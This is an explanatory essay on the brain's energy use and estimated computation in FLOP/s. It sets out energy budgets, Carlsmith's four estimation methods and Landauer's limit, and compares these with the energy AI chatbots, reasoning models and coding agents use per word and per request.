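The figure in the last row may still be too low. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, another review from December 2025, cites experiments in which blocking ATP production sharply reduced synapses' ability to recover the small packets that hold their transmitter.

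Both columns leave out housekeeping, the work any cell does to maintain itself, which takes between a quarter and a half of the total. Even when Howarth and colleagues added a quarter for housekeeping, their budget came to 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, while measurements in rats give 33 to 50. They think the housekeeping estimate is the most likely reason for the shortfall. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) blocked one process at a time in slices of young rats' brains and measured the oxygen level to find out what housekeeping consists of. Rebuilding the two main parts of the cells' internal scaffolding accounted for 25% and 22% of the slices' oxygen use, making fats accounted for another 18%, and making proteins accounted for little.

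On any of these energy budgets, only part of the brain's 20 watts goes to computation. Engl and colleagues put the share directly related to information processing at about half. The share also varies between tissues. Jamadar and colleagues put signalling at 70% of energy use in grey matter and 18% in white matter, the long insulated fibres that connect distant regions.

### Lennie's limit on firing

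If the cortex has a fixed energy supply and each spike uses a known amount, the average neuron can fire only a limited number of spikes. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, calculated that limit for humans. Human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses than a rat's, so Lennie scaled up the rodent figures and got 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules per spike, 3.3 times the figure for a rat.

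Glucose measurements imply that the human cortex makes about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. Ion pumps use half of that, mostly to keep neurons and their supporting cells at their resting voltages. This leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute to pump back the ions that spikes let in. The cortex has 19 billion neurons, and pumping back the ions from each spike takes 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP molecules, so the remaining ATP can support 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or about one every six seconds.

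Some of the inputs are uncertain, and Lennie also tried a set of assumptions that all lowered the energy per spike or raised the energy available. These raised the estimate to 0.94 spikes a second. Lennie also used the old squid factor. Replacing it with 1.24 raises the main estimate only to about 0.22, because currents in the receiving cells made up more than half of the energy a spike uses.

Neurons can fire far faster than this, up to 100 times a second in a monkey doing a task, so most of the others must be nearly silent. If a strong signal means ten spikes in a fifth of a second, the cortex has enough energy for only one neuron in 312 to send one at any moment. An average of just 1.8 spikes a second per neuron across the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

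Other authors use much higher average firing rates. Howarth and colleagues assume four spikes a second in the rat's cortex, and Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* gives the same number for neurons in general. Part of the gap may be a real difference between species, since human cortex burns glucose at about a third of the rat's rate per gram. Part may come from the recordings, because electrodes detect active neurons more easily than silent ones. Estimates of the brain's computation based on counting spikes can vary by a factor of about 25, depending on which rate in this range they use.

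### Does communication cost 35 times more than computation?

In 2021, William Levy and Victoria Calvert broke down the human cortex's energy use by purpose rather than by part of the cell. They estimated that computation uses about 0.1 watts of ATP and long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts. Most of the remainder of the brain's 17 to 20 watts goes to maintenance, heat lost in making ATP, and regions outside the cortex.

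The figure of 0.1 watts depends on how one separates computation from communication. *Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021), a commentary published with the audit, defines communication as moving information from one place to another without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain, and computation as transforming inputs into an output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as estimating something about the signals it receives and encoding the estimate in the timing of its spikes. They measure the energy used for computation as the ATP needed to undo the excitatory currents that flow into the cell while it forms its estimate, and they count sending the spike onward as communication.

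The line between computation and communication could also reasonably be drawn around brain areas instead of neurons. Balasubramanian describes the brain as a network of areas, each containing a network of neurons that together compute the area's function. The energy used to send signals between two neurons in the same area counts as communication if the unit is the neuron, but as computation if the unit is the area. In the same way, signals between transistors are part of a calculator's computation when it adds.

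In earlier work, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) used a narrower definition of computation and assigned 99.998% of the energy to communication, a ratio of about 50,000 to one. Lennie's budget for human cortex gives a much lower ratio. Currents in the receiving cells use 52% of the energy of a spike there, so counting them as computation and the rest of the spike as communication gives a ratio of roughly one to one. Adding the energy used to maintain the neurons' resting voltages to communication raises it to about five to one. That is still well below 35 to one, so the audits probably differ in their estimates of how much energy each process uses as well as in which processes they count as computation.

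Balasubramanian still thinks the distinction is useful. At a workshop described in the Santa Fe Institute's *Virtual workshop takes hard think about thinking*, he said that much of what neuroscience has traditionally called computation is really communication. But the 0.1 watts can't serve as an efficiency benchmark by itself, because a neuron whose estimate never reaches another cell contributes nothing to behaviour. A chip's arithmetic also uses little energy when considered in isolation. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 64,000 times as much for fetching them from memory. A comparison that leaves out the energy used to move information has to leave it out for both brains and chips.

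### How the brain keeps its power low

Much of the brain's economy consists of sending fewer signals, and sending them less far.

Neurons fire slowly. In theory, a neuron could fire about 500 times a second and would convey the most information at about 250, but Zahid Padamsey, a neuroscientist at Weill Cornell Medicine-Qatar, told Quanta Magazine that evolution has instead maximised the information sent per ATP, which favours rates below ten a second. Few neurons are also active at once. Lennie calculates that firing ten spikes in a fifth of a second takes a neuron more than a hundred times as much energy as maintaining its resting voltage over the same period, so it takes less energy to keep many neurons and use a few at a time. In the models Lennie cites, the best fraction to have active at once is between 1% and 4%. Going much lower would have a drawback, as Jamadar and colleagues report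 theoretical work in which a less active brain would be slow to start on a new task.

The chips that run AI mostly multiply whole grids of numbers at once, whereas a network of neurons is sparse in both its connections and its activity (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026, *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*).

The brain also keeps its memory where it does its processing. Each synapse both stores its weight and applies it to signals as they arrive. A conventional chip holds a model's weights in memory and must move them to the circuits that do the arithmetic, which is the step that uses the most energy in the comparison above. The brain still uses energy to move signals between neurons, but it doesn't have to fetch the weights.

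When signals have to travel, short wiring saves energy. Most connections in the brain are local and are packed in three dimensions, while most circuits on a chip lie in a thin layer. Long fibres make up about half the brain, but *Making BREAD* points out that they use less energy than grey matter because they have few ion channels. Two distant neurons are very unlikely to connect directly, but a signal can still get from one to the other through only a few connections.

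The brain also tolerates noise. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the synapse releases transmitter only about 20% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine. (Lennie assumed 50%.) Each failure saves the energy needed for the release and for the current in the receiving cell. Thousands of synapses feed each neuron, so it can respond to their combined effect even though individual synapses often fail. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* tests the idea in an artificial network that learns to recognise objects in pictures. Random release improved the network's energy efficiency, measured by how much information the network conveyed about the object for a given strength of synaptic signal. This result comes from a simulation, and Jamadar and colleagues say that much of the work on how brains trade energy against performance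 still rests on models.

### What one task adds

In 1955 Sokoloff, Mangold and colleagues used the nitrous oxide method to find out how much energy thinking takes. They measured people lying still, as relaxed as the procedure allowed, and again while they did mental arithmetic. The brain's total energy use hardly changed. Raichle (2015), in *The restless brain*, credits this group with first noticing how little a task adds, and says the increase is often less than 5%.

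Jamadar and colleagues also find, from later brain imaging, that the brain uses about 5% more glucose during goal-directed thinking than at rest. Glucose use can change much more in particular regions. Lennie cites studies in which the visual cortex used about 50% more glucose when people went from darkness to viewing a rich flickering pattern. But the visual cortex is a small part of the brain, and some regions that are active at rest become less active during a task.

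Besides upkeep, resting brains consolidate memories, run through plans and regulate the body. Jordan Theriault, a neuroscientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that most of the brain's energy goes to managing the body and finding its way through a complicated environment. Researchers don't know exactly how the resting load divides among these jobs.

This leaves at least two defensible answers to how much energy an hour of translation takes. The brain uses about 20 watt-hours, but it would have used about 19 if the translator had spent the hour looking out of the window, so translating added about one. For the energy a brain needs to translate at all, 20 is the better answer, because the resting activity keeps the translator's knowledge of both languages intact and ready for use. Some of the 20 also keeps the translator breathing, which a machine wouldn't need to do, but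 nobody can say how much to subtract. A comparison with a computer should at least count idle power for both or for neither.

Neither answer includes the energy used to build the brain. According to Jamadar and colleagues, the brain takes up to half of the body's resting energy in early childhood, partly to remodel synapses. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives 87% for newborns and 44% at the age of five, while *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives 75% for newborns. The newborn's share is so large because the rest of the body uses little energy. The brain itself uses only about 120 kilocalories a day, or 6 watts.

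## How much computation does the brain perform?

Physiologists can calculate the brain's power from the oxygen it uses, but they can't count its computation in FLOP, because neurons don't do arithmetic on pairs of numbers. A person multiplying ten-digit numbers with pencil and paper manages far less than one FLOP/s. Simulating every molecule in that person's head would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s, according to an estimate by the neuroscientist Henry Markram that Carlsmith reports. Neither number is a useful estimate of how fast a computer has to be to do what a person does.

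Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who consulted more than 30 experts, looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to do any cognitive task as well as the human brain does. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of the longer report, Carlsmith compares the brain to an old steel bridge. Someone might calculate that 100,000 bricks would be enough to build a new bridge that does the same job. The minimum could still be much lower, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

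No single FLOP/s figure is equivalent to a brain either, because the figure depends on whether the computer has to work the way the brain does, has to run a program that engineers could find by training, or only has to produce the same results. Carlsmith requires only the same results and estimates the computation in four ways, starting with a model of the brain's cells.

### Counting spikes at synapses

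Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce the brain's abilities. The model can leave out most of what happens inside a cell, as long as the cell still sends the right signals to other cells.

The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in all. Carlsmith assumes an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, mostly because of Lennie's energy budget, which allowed the average cortical neuron only 0.16. He then allows 1 to 100 FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse:

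(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

One FLOP is enough if a spike only raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by the synaptic weight, since that is a single addition. The addition doesn't have to be precise. Most estimates of the information in a synapse's strength are around five bits or less, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits. The upper figure of 100 FLOP allows for details that addition misses. For example, the current that a spike sets off takes some 20 milliseconds to rise and fade, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for that.

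The model also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of synapses for every neuron, but simulations usually update every neuron about a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived, which makes up for the smaller number of neurons. A simple threshold unit like those in AI models, updated every 10 milliseconds, takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹³ for the brain. A two-equation model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which can reproduce many of the firing patterns of real neurons, brings the total to about 10¹⁵. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which follow the flow of different ions through the membrane, bring it to about 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thinks these equations are more detailed than necessary.

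Nobody knows how the brain learns, so the allowance for learning is less certain. In the simplest theories, each update to a synaptic weight takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Gradient descent, the method that trains most AI models, roughly doubles the computation of running a network. Both fit within 100 FLOP per spike. Some changes in the brain are also too slow to add much. In two weeks, for example, adult mice replaced only 3% to 5% of the small spines that carry synapses.

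Carlsmith adds no extra computation to his estimate for the brain's other kinds of signalling, because most of them are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of a peptide, a large signalling molecule that spreads to whole groups of cells. The electric field around active neurons changes a neighbouring neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt, but that neuron needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire.

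The allowances for synapses, firing and learning all give about the same range, but they don't confirm one another. Carlsmith started from one FLOP per spike, saw that 100 FLOPs would cover many complications, and calls his low and high choices "neither principled nor fully independent". The agreement among older estimates is also less impressive than it seems, because most of them come from the same multiplication with different inputs.

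The result depends heavily on the assumed firing rate and on counting computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Using the four spikes a second that Howarth and colleagues assumed for rats would raise the top of the range to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

### Scaling up from vision

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computer's computation to the size of the whole brain. This avoids most questions about cells.

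Moravec used the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres. He treated each fibre as reporting on edges and movement in one patch of the scene ten times a second. From his experience with robot vision, he allowed 100 calculations for each report:

1,000,000 fibres × 10 reports per second × 100 calculations = 10⁹ calculations per second

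The brain is a thousand to a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether size is measured by neurons, weight, energy use or synapses. Scaling up the retina's estimated computation by these factors gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain.

But besides detecting edges and movement, the retina adjusts to changes in light, anticipates the path of a moving object, and signals when an expected flash doesn't come. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes of retinal cells in salamanders and primates. If the networks are a good guide, a whole human retina would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a brain 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence for a higher figure, partly because nobody has run such a network for a million cells. The networks may also use more computation than the task requires. One needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s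 to predict the spikes of 2,500 salamander cells from small black-and-white images, while a program that names the objects in ten larger colour photographs a second needs half that.

That program, EfficientNet-B2, is the basis for another estimate, from the visual cortex. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, using 10⁹ FLOP per photograph. People can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping up with them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex has between 1% and 10% of the brain's neurons, but it does much besides naming objects, and people recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing. As a middle case, Carlsmith supposes that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and that a program fully as good as a person would need 100 times the computation:

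10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Other assumptions give estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. The mechanistic method gives almost the same range, but the agreement is weak evidence that the range is right, because Carlsmith calls his figures for the share of cortex and for the extra computation "very made-up".

### Comparing how information moves

The communication method compares how much information brains and computers can move. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, used a benchmark that measures how fast a computer can follow links through a large random network. The group counted each spike passing through a synapse as following one link, and estimated that the brain follows 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ links a second. Eight leading supercomputers could do 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link they followed per second. At the same ratio, the brain would perform the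 equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, instead compared the brain with Nvidia's V100 chip, which can do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He thought the brain moved information no better than the chip, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The two results are at least a hundred times apart. Carlsmith had not checked either, and it isn't obvious why evolution would have produced the same balance between moving and processing information that supercomputer designers chose.

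### Landauer's principle

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always has an energy cost. The least heat that a system must release when it erases one bit is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 K, this Landauer limit is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain running on 20 watts has 20 joules a second to spend, so it can erase at most

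20 ÷ (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Using 17 watts instead gives about 6 × 10²¹.

Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. When a chip adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5, the result doesn't show whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. An ideal computer that erased one bit per FLOP could do 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on the brain's power. According to Carlsmith, the figure falls to about 10²¹ for 8-bit arithmetic, and to about 10¹⁹ if the computer's multiplying circuits erase as many bits as current ones do.

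None of these figures is a strict upper bound on the FLOP/s needed to match a brain, because Landauer's principle limits only bit erasures. A computer that kept its intermediate results and later ran its steps backwards could, in theory, do a very long calculation while erasing almost nothing. A digital computer may also need many operations to imitate processes that take cells little energy.

Carlsmith still thinks it unlikely that matching the brain would take more computation than the limit suggests. Several experts he consulted were confident of this, mostly because they expected cells to use far more energy than the minimum. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum for the information they process. If that held for the whole brain, 20 watts would be enough to process roughly 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ bits a second.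 This is close to the mechanistic range, although bits and FLOPs are different units.

### What Carlsmith concludes

Carlsmith thinks that a computer doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could more likely than not match the brain at any cognitive task, if someone wrote the right program for it. On the same assumption, he puts the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required below 10%. These are his own judgements, and he reports no consensus among neuroscientists.

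In 2020, ten V100 GPUs, costing about $10,000 each, could together perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform 4 × 10¹⁷. A single AI chip can now exceed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic.

### How complicated is one neuron?

The figure could be much higher than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s if single neurons compute more than they do in the usual models. Most participants at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation expected that emulating a brain in enough detail would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. However, they were already interested in emulating brains, and an emulation may need more detail than a machine that only has to do the same tasks.

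Much of the disagreement concerns dendrites, the branching fibres that carry most of a neuron's synapses. In the simplest models, dendrites pass current to the cell body, which adds it up. Real dendrites can also produce their own spikes, and in one set of recordings from rats, these were five to ten times as frequent as spikes in the cell body.

Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and now runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested that the tree shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, a model without dendrites does 1,000 additions and then applies one non-linear function, for which Carlsmith allows 10 FLOP, making 1,010 FLOP in total. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own function before the cell body combines the results. The total is then 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. Even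 if the tree had as many branches as inputs, the total would grow only about elevenfold.

Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to a model that does some work for every input at every time step, whereas his own estimate counts a synapse only when a spike arrives. If 1,000 inputs each fire once a second, the neuron receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. If 100 branches had to recalculate their functions every millisecond whether or not a spike arrived, the computation could increase a hundredfold or more.

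In a 2021 paper, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure a neuron's complexity by training a deep neural network to imitate a detailed computer simulation of one, a large cell from the fifth layer of the cortex, as it received random inputs. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each could predict the simulated cell's spikes to the millisecond and explain about 95% of the variation in its voltage. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let much more current through when the surrounding membrane is already active, so the effect of one input depends on others nearby. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed this behaviour from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

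The seven-layer network does about 10 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, per millisecond of the cell's activity. That is about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons, which is more than Carlsmith thinks the whole brain is likely to need.

The figure for the whole brain is too high even if the network is the right model of that cell. About 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and have few synapses. By the same count, the cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and applying the network to those alone gives about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Beniaguev and his colleagues also expected that a smaller network could reproduce the cell's behavior. In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated cell with a model that has about 8,000 parameters. If such a model uses each parameter about once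 a millisecond, it needs around 10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is about a thousand times less than the original network needs, but still above Carlsmith's range.

Predicting a neuron may also take a network more computation than the neuron itself can do. For example, forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a living cortical neuron to recognise handwritten digits, as a network of this kind can. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could learn to do this. If one did, the case for high estimates would be much stronger.

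The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers had reached a similar total in 2015 by a different method. He treated each neuron as a small convolutional network, which passes filters over an image, and added up the operations the filters would need. He got 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which he considered a lower bound because it leaves out learning, glial cells and the chemistry of proteins. The four-digit answer is far more precise than its inputs. For instance, he gave the filters five time steps because people take 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object, or 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video.

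Dettmers's estimate also places almost all of the brain's computation in the cerebellum. Carlsmith estimates that the cerebellum uses less than 10% of the brain's energy, or under 2 watts. Even at the Landauer limit, 2 watts would allow only about 7 × 10²⁰ bit erasures a second, so the cerebellum would have to do the equivalent of more than one FLOP per erasure. Dettmers could answer that cells don't perform FLOP, but his number would then describe the computation needed to imitate the cerebellum with convolutional networks, and a different program might need much less.

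Dettmers used the estimate to argue that runaway progress in AI was unlikely this century. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he again argues from what he calls "the physical reality of computation".

### Why less might be enough

Carlsmith finds the arguments for figures below his range more persuasive than those for figures above it. One argument for lower figures comes from applying the mechanistic method to a chip, the V100. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per clock tick. With 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and 10⁹ ticks a second, the estimate would be 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can do. Counting spikes at synapses could overestimate the brain's computation in the same way if many neurons together do what a computer can do with one operation.

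There is some evidence that a computer could do the brain's tasks with less computation than it would take to simulate every neuron in detail. The activity of a local network of thousands of neurons seems to vary in only about ten independent ways. Neurons are also unreliable, so the brain may need many of them to represent a quantity that a computer can store as one number. Even the complicated electrical behaviour of a single neuron can amount to simple mathematics. In the circuit that makes a locust jump away from approaching objects, researchers think one neuron computes a logarithm, some addition and some multiplication, all of which a computer could do directly.

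The brain's output is slow as well. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that people's movements convey some 10 to 40 bits a second, and in 2025 Jieyu Zheng and Meister estimated about 10. The brain could still be doing a lot of computation, because even a short answer can take a lot of work to produce. For example, computers needed about 900 years of processor time to find the two prime factors of one number with roughly 800 bits.

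Nobody has derived the minimum computation AGI needs from estimates of the brain's computation. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's computation as a good upper bound for AGI, and mentions a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, that AGI working at human speed would need extremely little computation. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected it to need far more. The brain's example doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim, but it can't disprove it either, because a much better program than the brain's might exist.

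### Memory and bandwidth

FLOP/s measures only how fast a computer does arithmetic, not how much it can store or its bandwidth, which is how fast it can move stored information to the circuits that need it. Carlsmith assumes the computer has enough storage and bandwidth, and warns that you can't tell from his estimates alone which real machines could match a brain.

Memory requirements can greatly increase the amount of hardware needed. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses takes 100 to 1,000 terabytes. The largest version of the V100 had 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about 3,000 of them to hold even 100 terabytes, although ten would supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. When Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, the synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes, more than he had, so his program recomputed the network's connections at every time step.

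Bandwidth is at least as hard to provide. On Carlsmith's figures, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second, and a computer has to look up a weight for each one. At one byte per weight, its memory must deliver 10 to 1,000 terabytes a second, while a V100's memory delivers about 0.9. (Christiano's comparison was more favorable to the chip because he estimated the signals that travel between neurons, which don't include weight lookups, since a synapse doesn't have to fetch its own weight.) AI companies ease this problem by answering many users at once, so that the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for all of them. That doesn't help a machine that, like a brain, has to follow a single stream of experience.

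Moving data between chips slows computers down too. China's Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2013, scored about 34 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on the benchmark used to rank supercomputers. It scored 0.58 × 10¹⁵, less than 2% as much, on a benchmark that requires more communication between the computer's parts and that Dettmers considers closer to practical use. He adds that deep learning would run more slowly on some highly ranked supercomputers than on a desktop computer.

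## Does AI use more energy than the brain for the same work?

A chatbot's short reply takes about as much energy as a brain uses in a minute. A coding agent, a program that plans and writes software on its own, may take as much for one request as a brain uses in seven or eight hours. Comparing their efficiency also requires knowing how long a person would need for the same job and how good the result would be. The answer also depends on whether the comparison counts only the brain, at 20 watts, or the whole resting body, at about 100 watts, and whether it counts only the chip or also the rest of the server, the cooling and a share of the training.

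People also confuse power with energy. Power, in watts, is the rate at which a system uses energy, in joules. The chips that run large AI models each draw hundreds of watts, far more than a brain, but they work much faster. A machine that draws 100 times the power for a hundredth of the time uses the same amount of energy.

### Joules per word

People in conversation speak about 200 words a minute. A 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules in that minute, or 6 joules per word. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compared the brain's energy use per word with that of 12 language models, using measurements from ML.Energy, a public benchmark, on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. It assumed that people speak 100 to 300 words a minute and that a model processes two tokens per word. On those assumptions, the models used clearly less energy per word than people did.

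Assuming two tokens per word overstates the models' energy use, because most English text needs fewer. Attributing the brain's full 20 watts to speech favours the models by raising the human figure. Olin-Ammentorp defends this choice by arguing that a brain can't stop seeing, hearing and running the body while it talks. Counting only the watt or so that a demanding task adds to the brain's resting power would lower the human figure to 0.3 joules per word.

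Speech is also one of the fastest ways people produce words. Someone who writes 500 finished words an hour uses 144 joules of brain energy per word, 24 times as much as a speaker. The comparison also ignores quality, so a word of small talk counts as much as a word in a contract.

The models' low figures depend on serving many users at once, which engineers call batching. Olin-Ammentorp approximates the energy per token as

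E(b) ≈ (mb + k)/b = m + k/b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, m is the energy that each request adds, and k is the energy that stays the same however many requests share the step. Most of k goes on fetching the model's weights from memory. As b grows, each user's share of k shrinks, though everyone waits longer for the next token.

In *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, Adolf (2026) calculates the energy needed to read a model from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, fills 35 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it to produce the next token. With the kind of memory that data-centre chips use, this takes about 1.1 joules. If one read serves 32 users, each user's share is about 0.03 joules.

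A model uses more energy per word when it serves one person than when it runs in a busy data centre. Using Apple's measurements of a desktop computer with its M5 Ultra chip, Adolf calculates that a model with 27 billion parameters uses at most 15 joules per token. At two tokens per word, that is at most 30 joules per word, five times what a speaker's brain uses. Storing the weights at lower precision could cut this to between 8 and 10 joules. The brain, which also serves only one person, therefore uses less energy per word than the desktop computer but more than a busy data centre.

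### Energy per chatbot reply

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the energy that Google's Gemini assistant used to answer real users' text requests. The median request in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours. The AI chips used 0.14 of that, and the processors and memory around them used 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for surges in demand used 0.02, and cooling and power conversion used another 0.02. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres gives 0.10 watt-hours. These figures exclude training, outside networks and the user's own device.

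Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours. He gave no method, as Elsworth and colleagues point out, so nobody outside the company can tell what the figure includes.

A brain uses 0.24 watt-hours in 43 seconds and 0.34 in 61, enough time for a person to speak 140 to 200 words, about the length of a short chatbot reply. On this wider count, chatbots and speakers use roughly the same energy per word, and the models' clear lead in Olin-Ammentorp's comparison mostly disappears. This is partly because ML.Energy measures only the energy used by the AI chips, whereas Google's total is 1.72 times what its AI chips use. The chatbot still uses much less energy than a person who has to look something up or type out the answer.

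These comparisons go out of date quickly. Google cut the energy used by its median request 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly through better models. In May 2024 the median would have been about 8 watt-hours, or what the brain uses in 24 minutes. The median also doesn't reflect the requests that use the most energy, because a few very long ones can raise the average a lot but hardly change the median.

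*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy that AI uses per task and records what each one counted. For a short chat answer, the estimates range from 0.032 to 3.3 watt-hours, even after corrections for what some of them left out. The lowest is for a small model, and the highest dates from 2023. The five estimates for the standard version of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a service of similar size, all fall between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours.

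### Zador's factor of 100

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador seems to contradict all this. He writes in The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* that a real-time conversation with a model such as ChatGPT requires at least 100 times the power of the entire human brain. He gives no source for the figure, but thinks it understates the brain's advantage because only a small part of the brain's energy goes into holding a conversation.

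A hundred brains use 2,000 watts, which is a plausible figure for the group of chips that holds a large model. But those chips serve many conversations at once. If a 2,000-watt machine writes 50 tokens a second for each of 32 users, at two tokens per word, it produces 800 words a second and uses 2.5 joules per word. With a single user, it would use 80 joules per word. Zador and Olin-Ammentorp could therefore both be right about the same machine, which would draw as much power as 100 brains but use less than half a brain's energy per word.

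If Zador means one user's share of the power, his figure is much too high for an ordinary chat today. One 0.24 watt-hour reply a minute averages about 14 watts. At 0.34 watt-hours per reply, the average is about 20 watts, the same as one brain.

Zador's second point holds up better. If a conversation adds only a watt to the brain's resting power, an AI chat that draws 14 watts uses 14 times as much energy as the extra thinking. Excluding the machines' idle power too would hardly change this ratio, since idle machines account for only about a tenth of Google's figure.

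### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and every token uses energy. Bahi's central estimate for a reasoning answer is 4.7 watt-hours, with a range from 1.1 to 34. Nine of the ten estimates behind that figure come from one modelling study. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites 33.8 watt-hours for a GPT-5 request at a high reasoning setting, with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output.

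For coding agents, the best evidence comes from individual users' records. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his own use of Anthropic's agent Claude Code. His 1,138 typed requests led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. Only 0.4% of the tokens were output, and about 96% were previously processed text that the agent read again at each new step.

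Re-reading text takes less energy than processing new text, but AI companies don't publish how much less. Hausfather assumed it takes 10% as much, and also tried 1% and 25%. His best estimate for the eight weeks is 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 watt-hours per request, with a range of 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours for the total.

| Task | Energy used by AI | Brain time at 20 watts | Whole-body time at 100 watts |
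|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text request | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Average ChatGPT query (Altman's figure) | 0.34 Wh | 61 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Long GPT-5 request, high reasoning | 33.8 Wh | 1 hour 41 minutes | 20 minutes |
| One request to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

Over the same eight weeks, Hausfather's agents used more energy than his whole body would have used at rest (about 134 kilowatt-hours, including about 27 for his brain).

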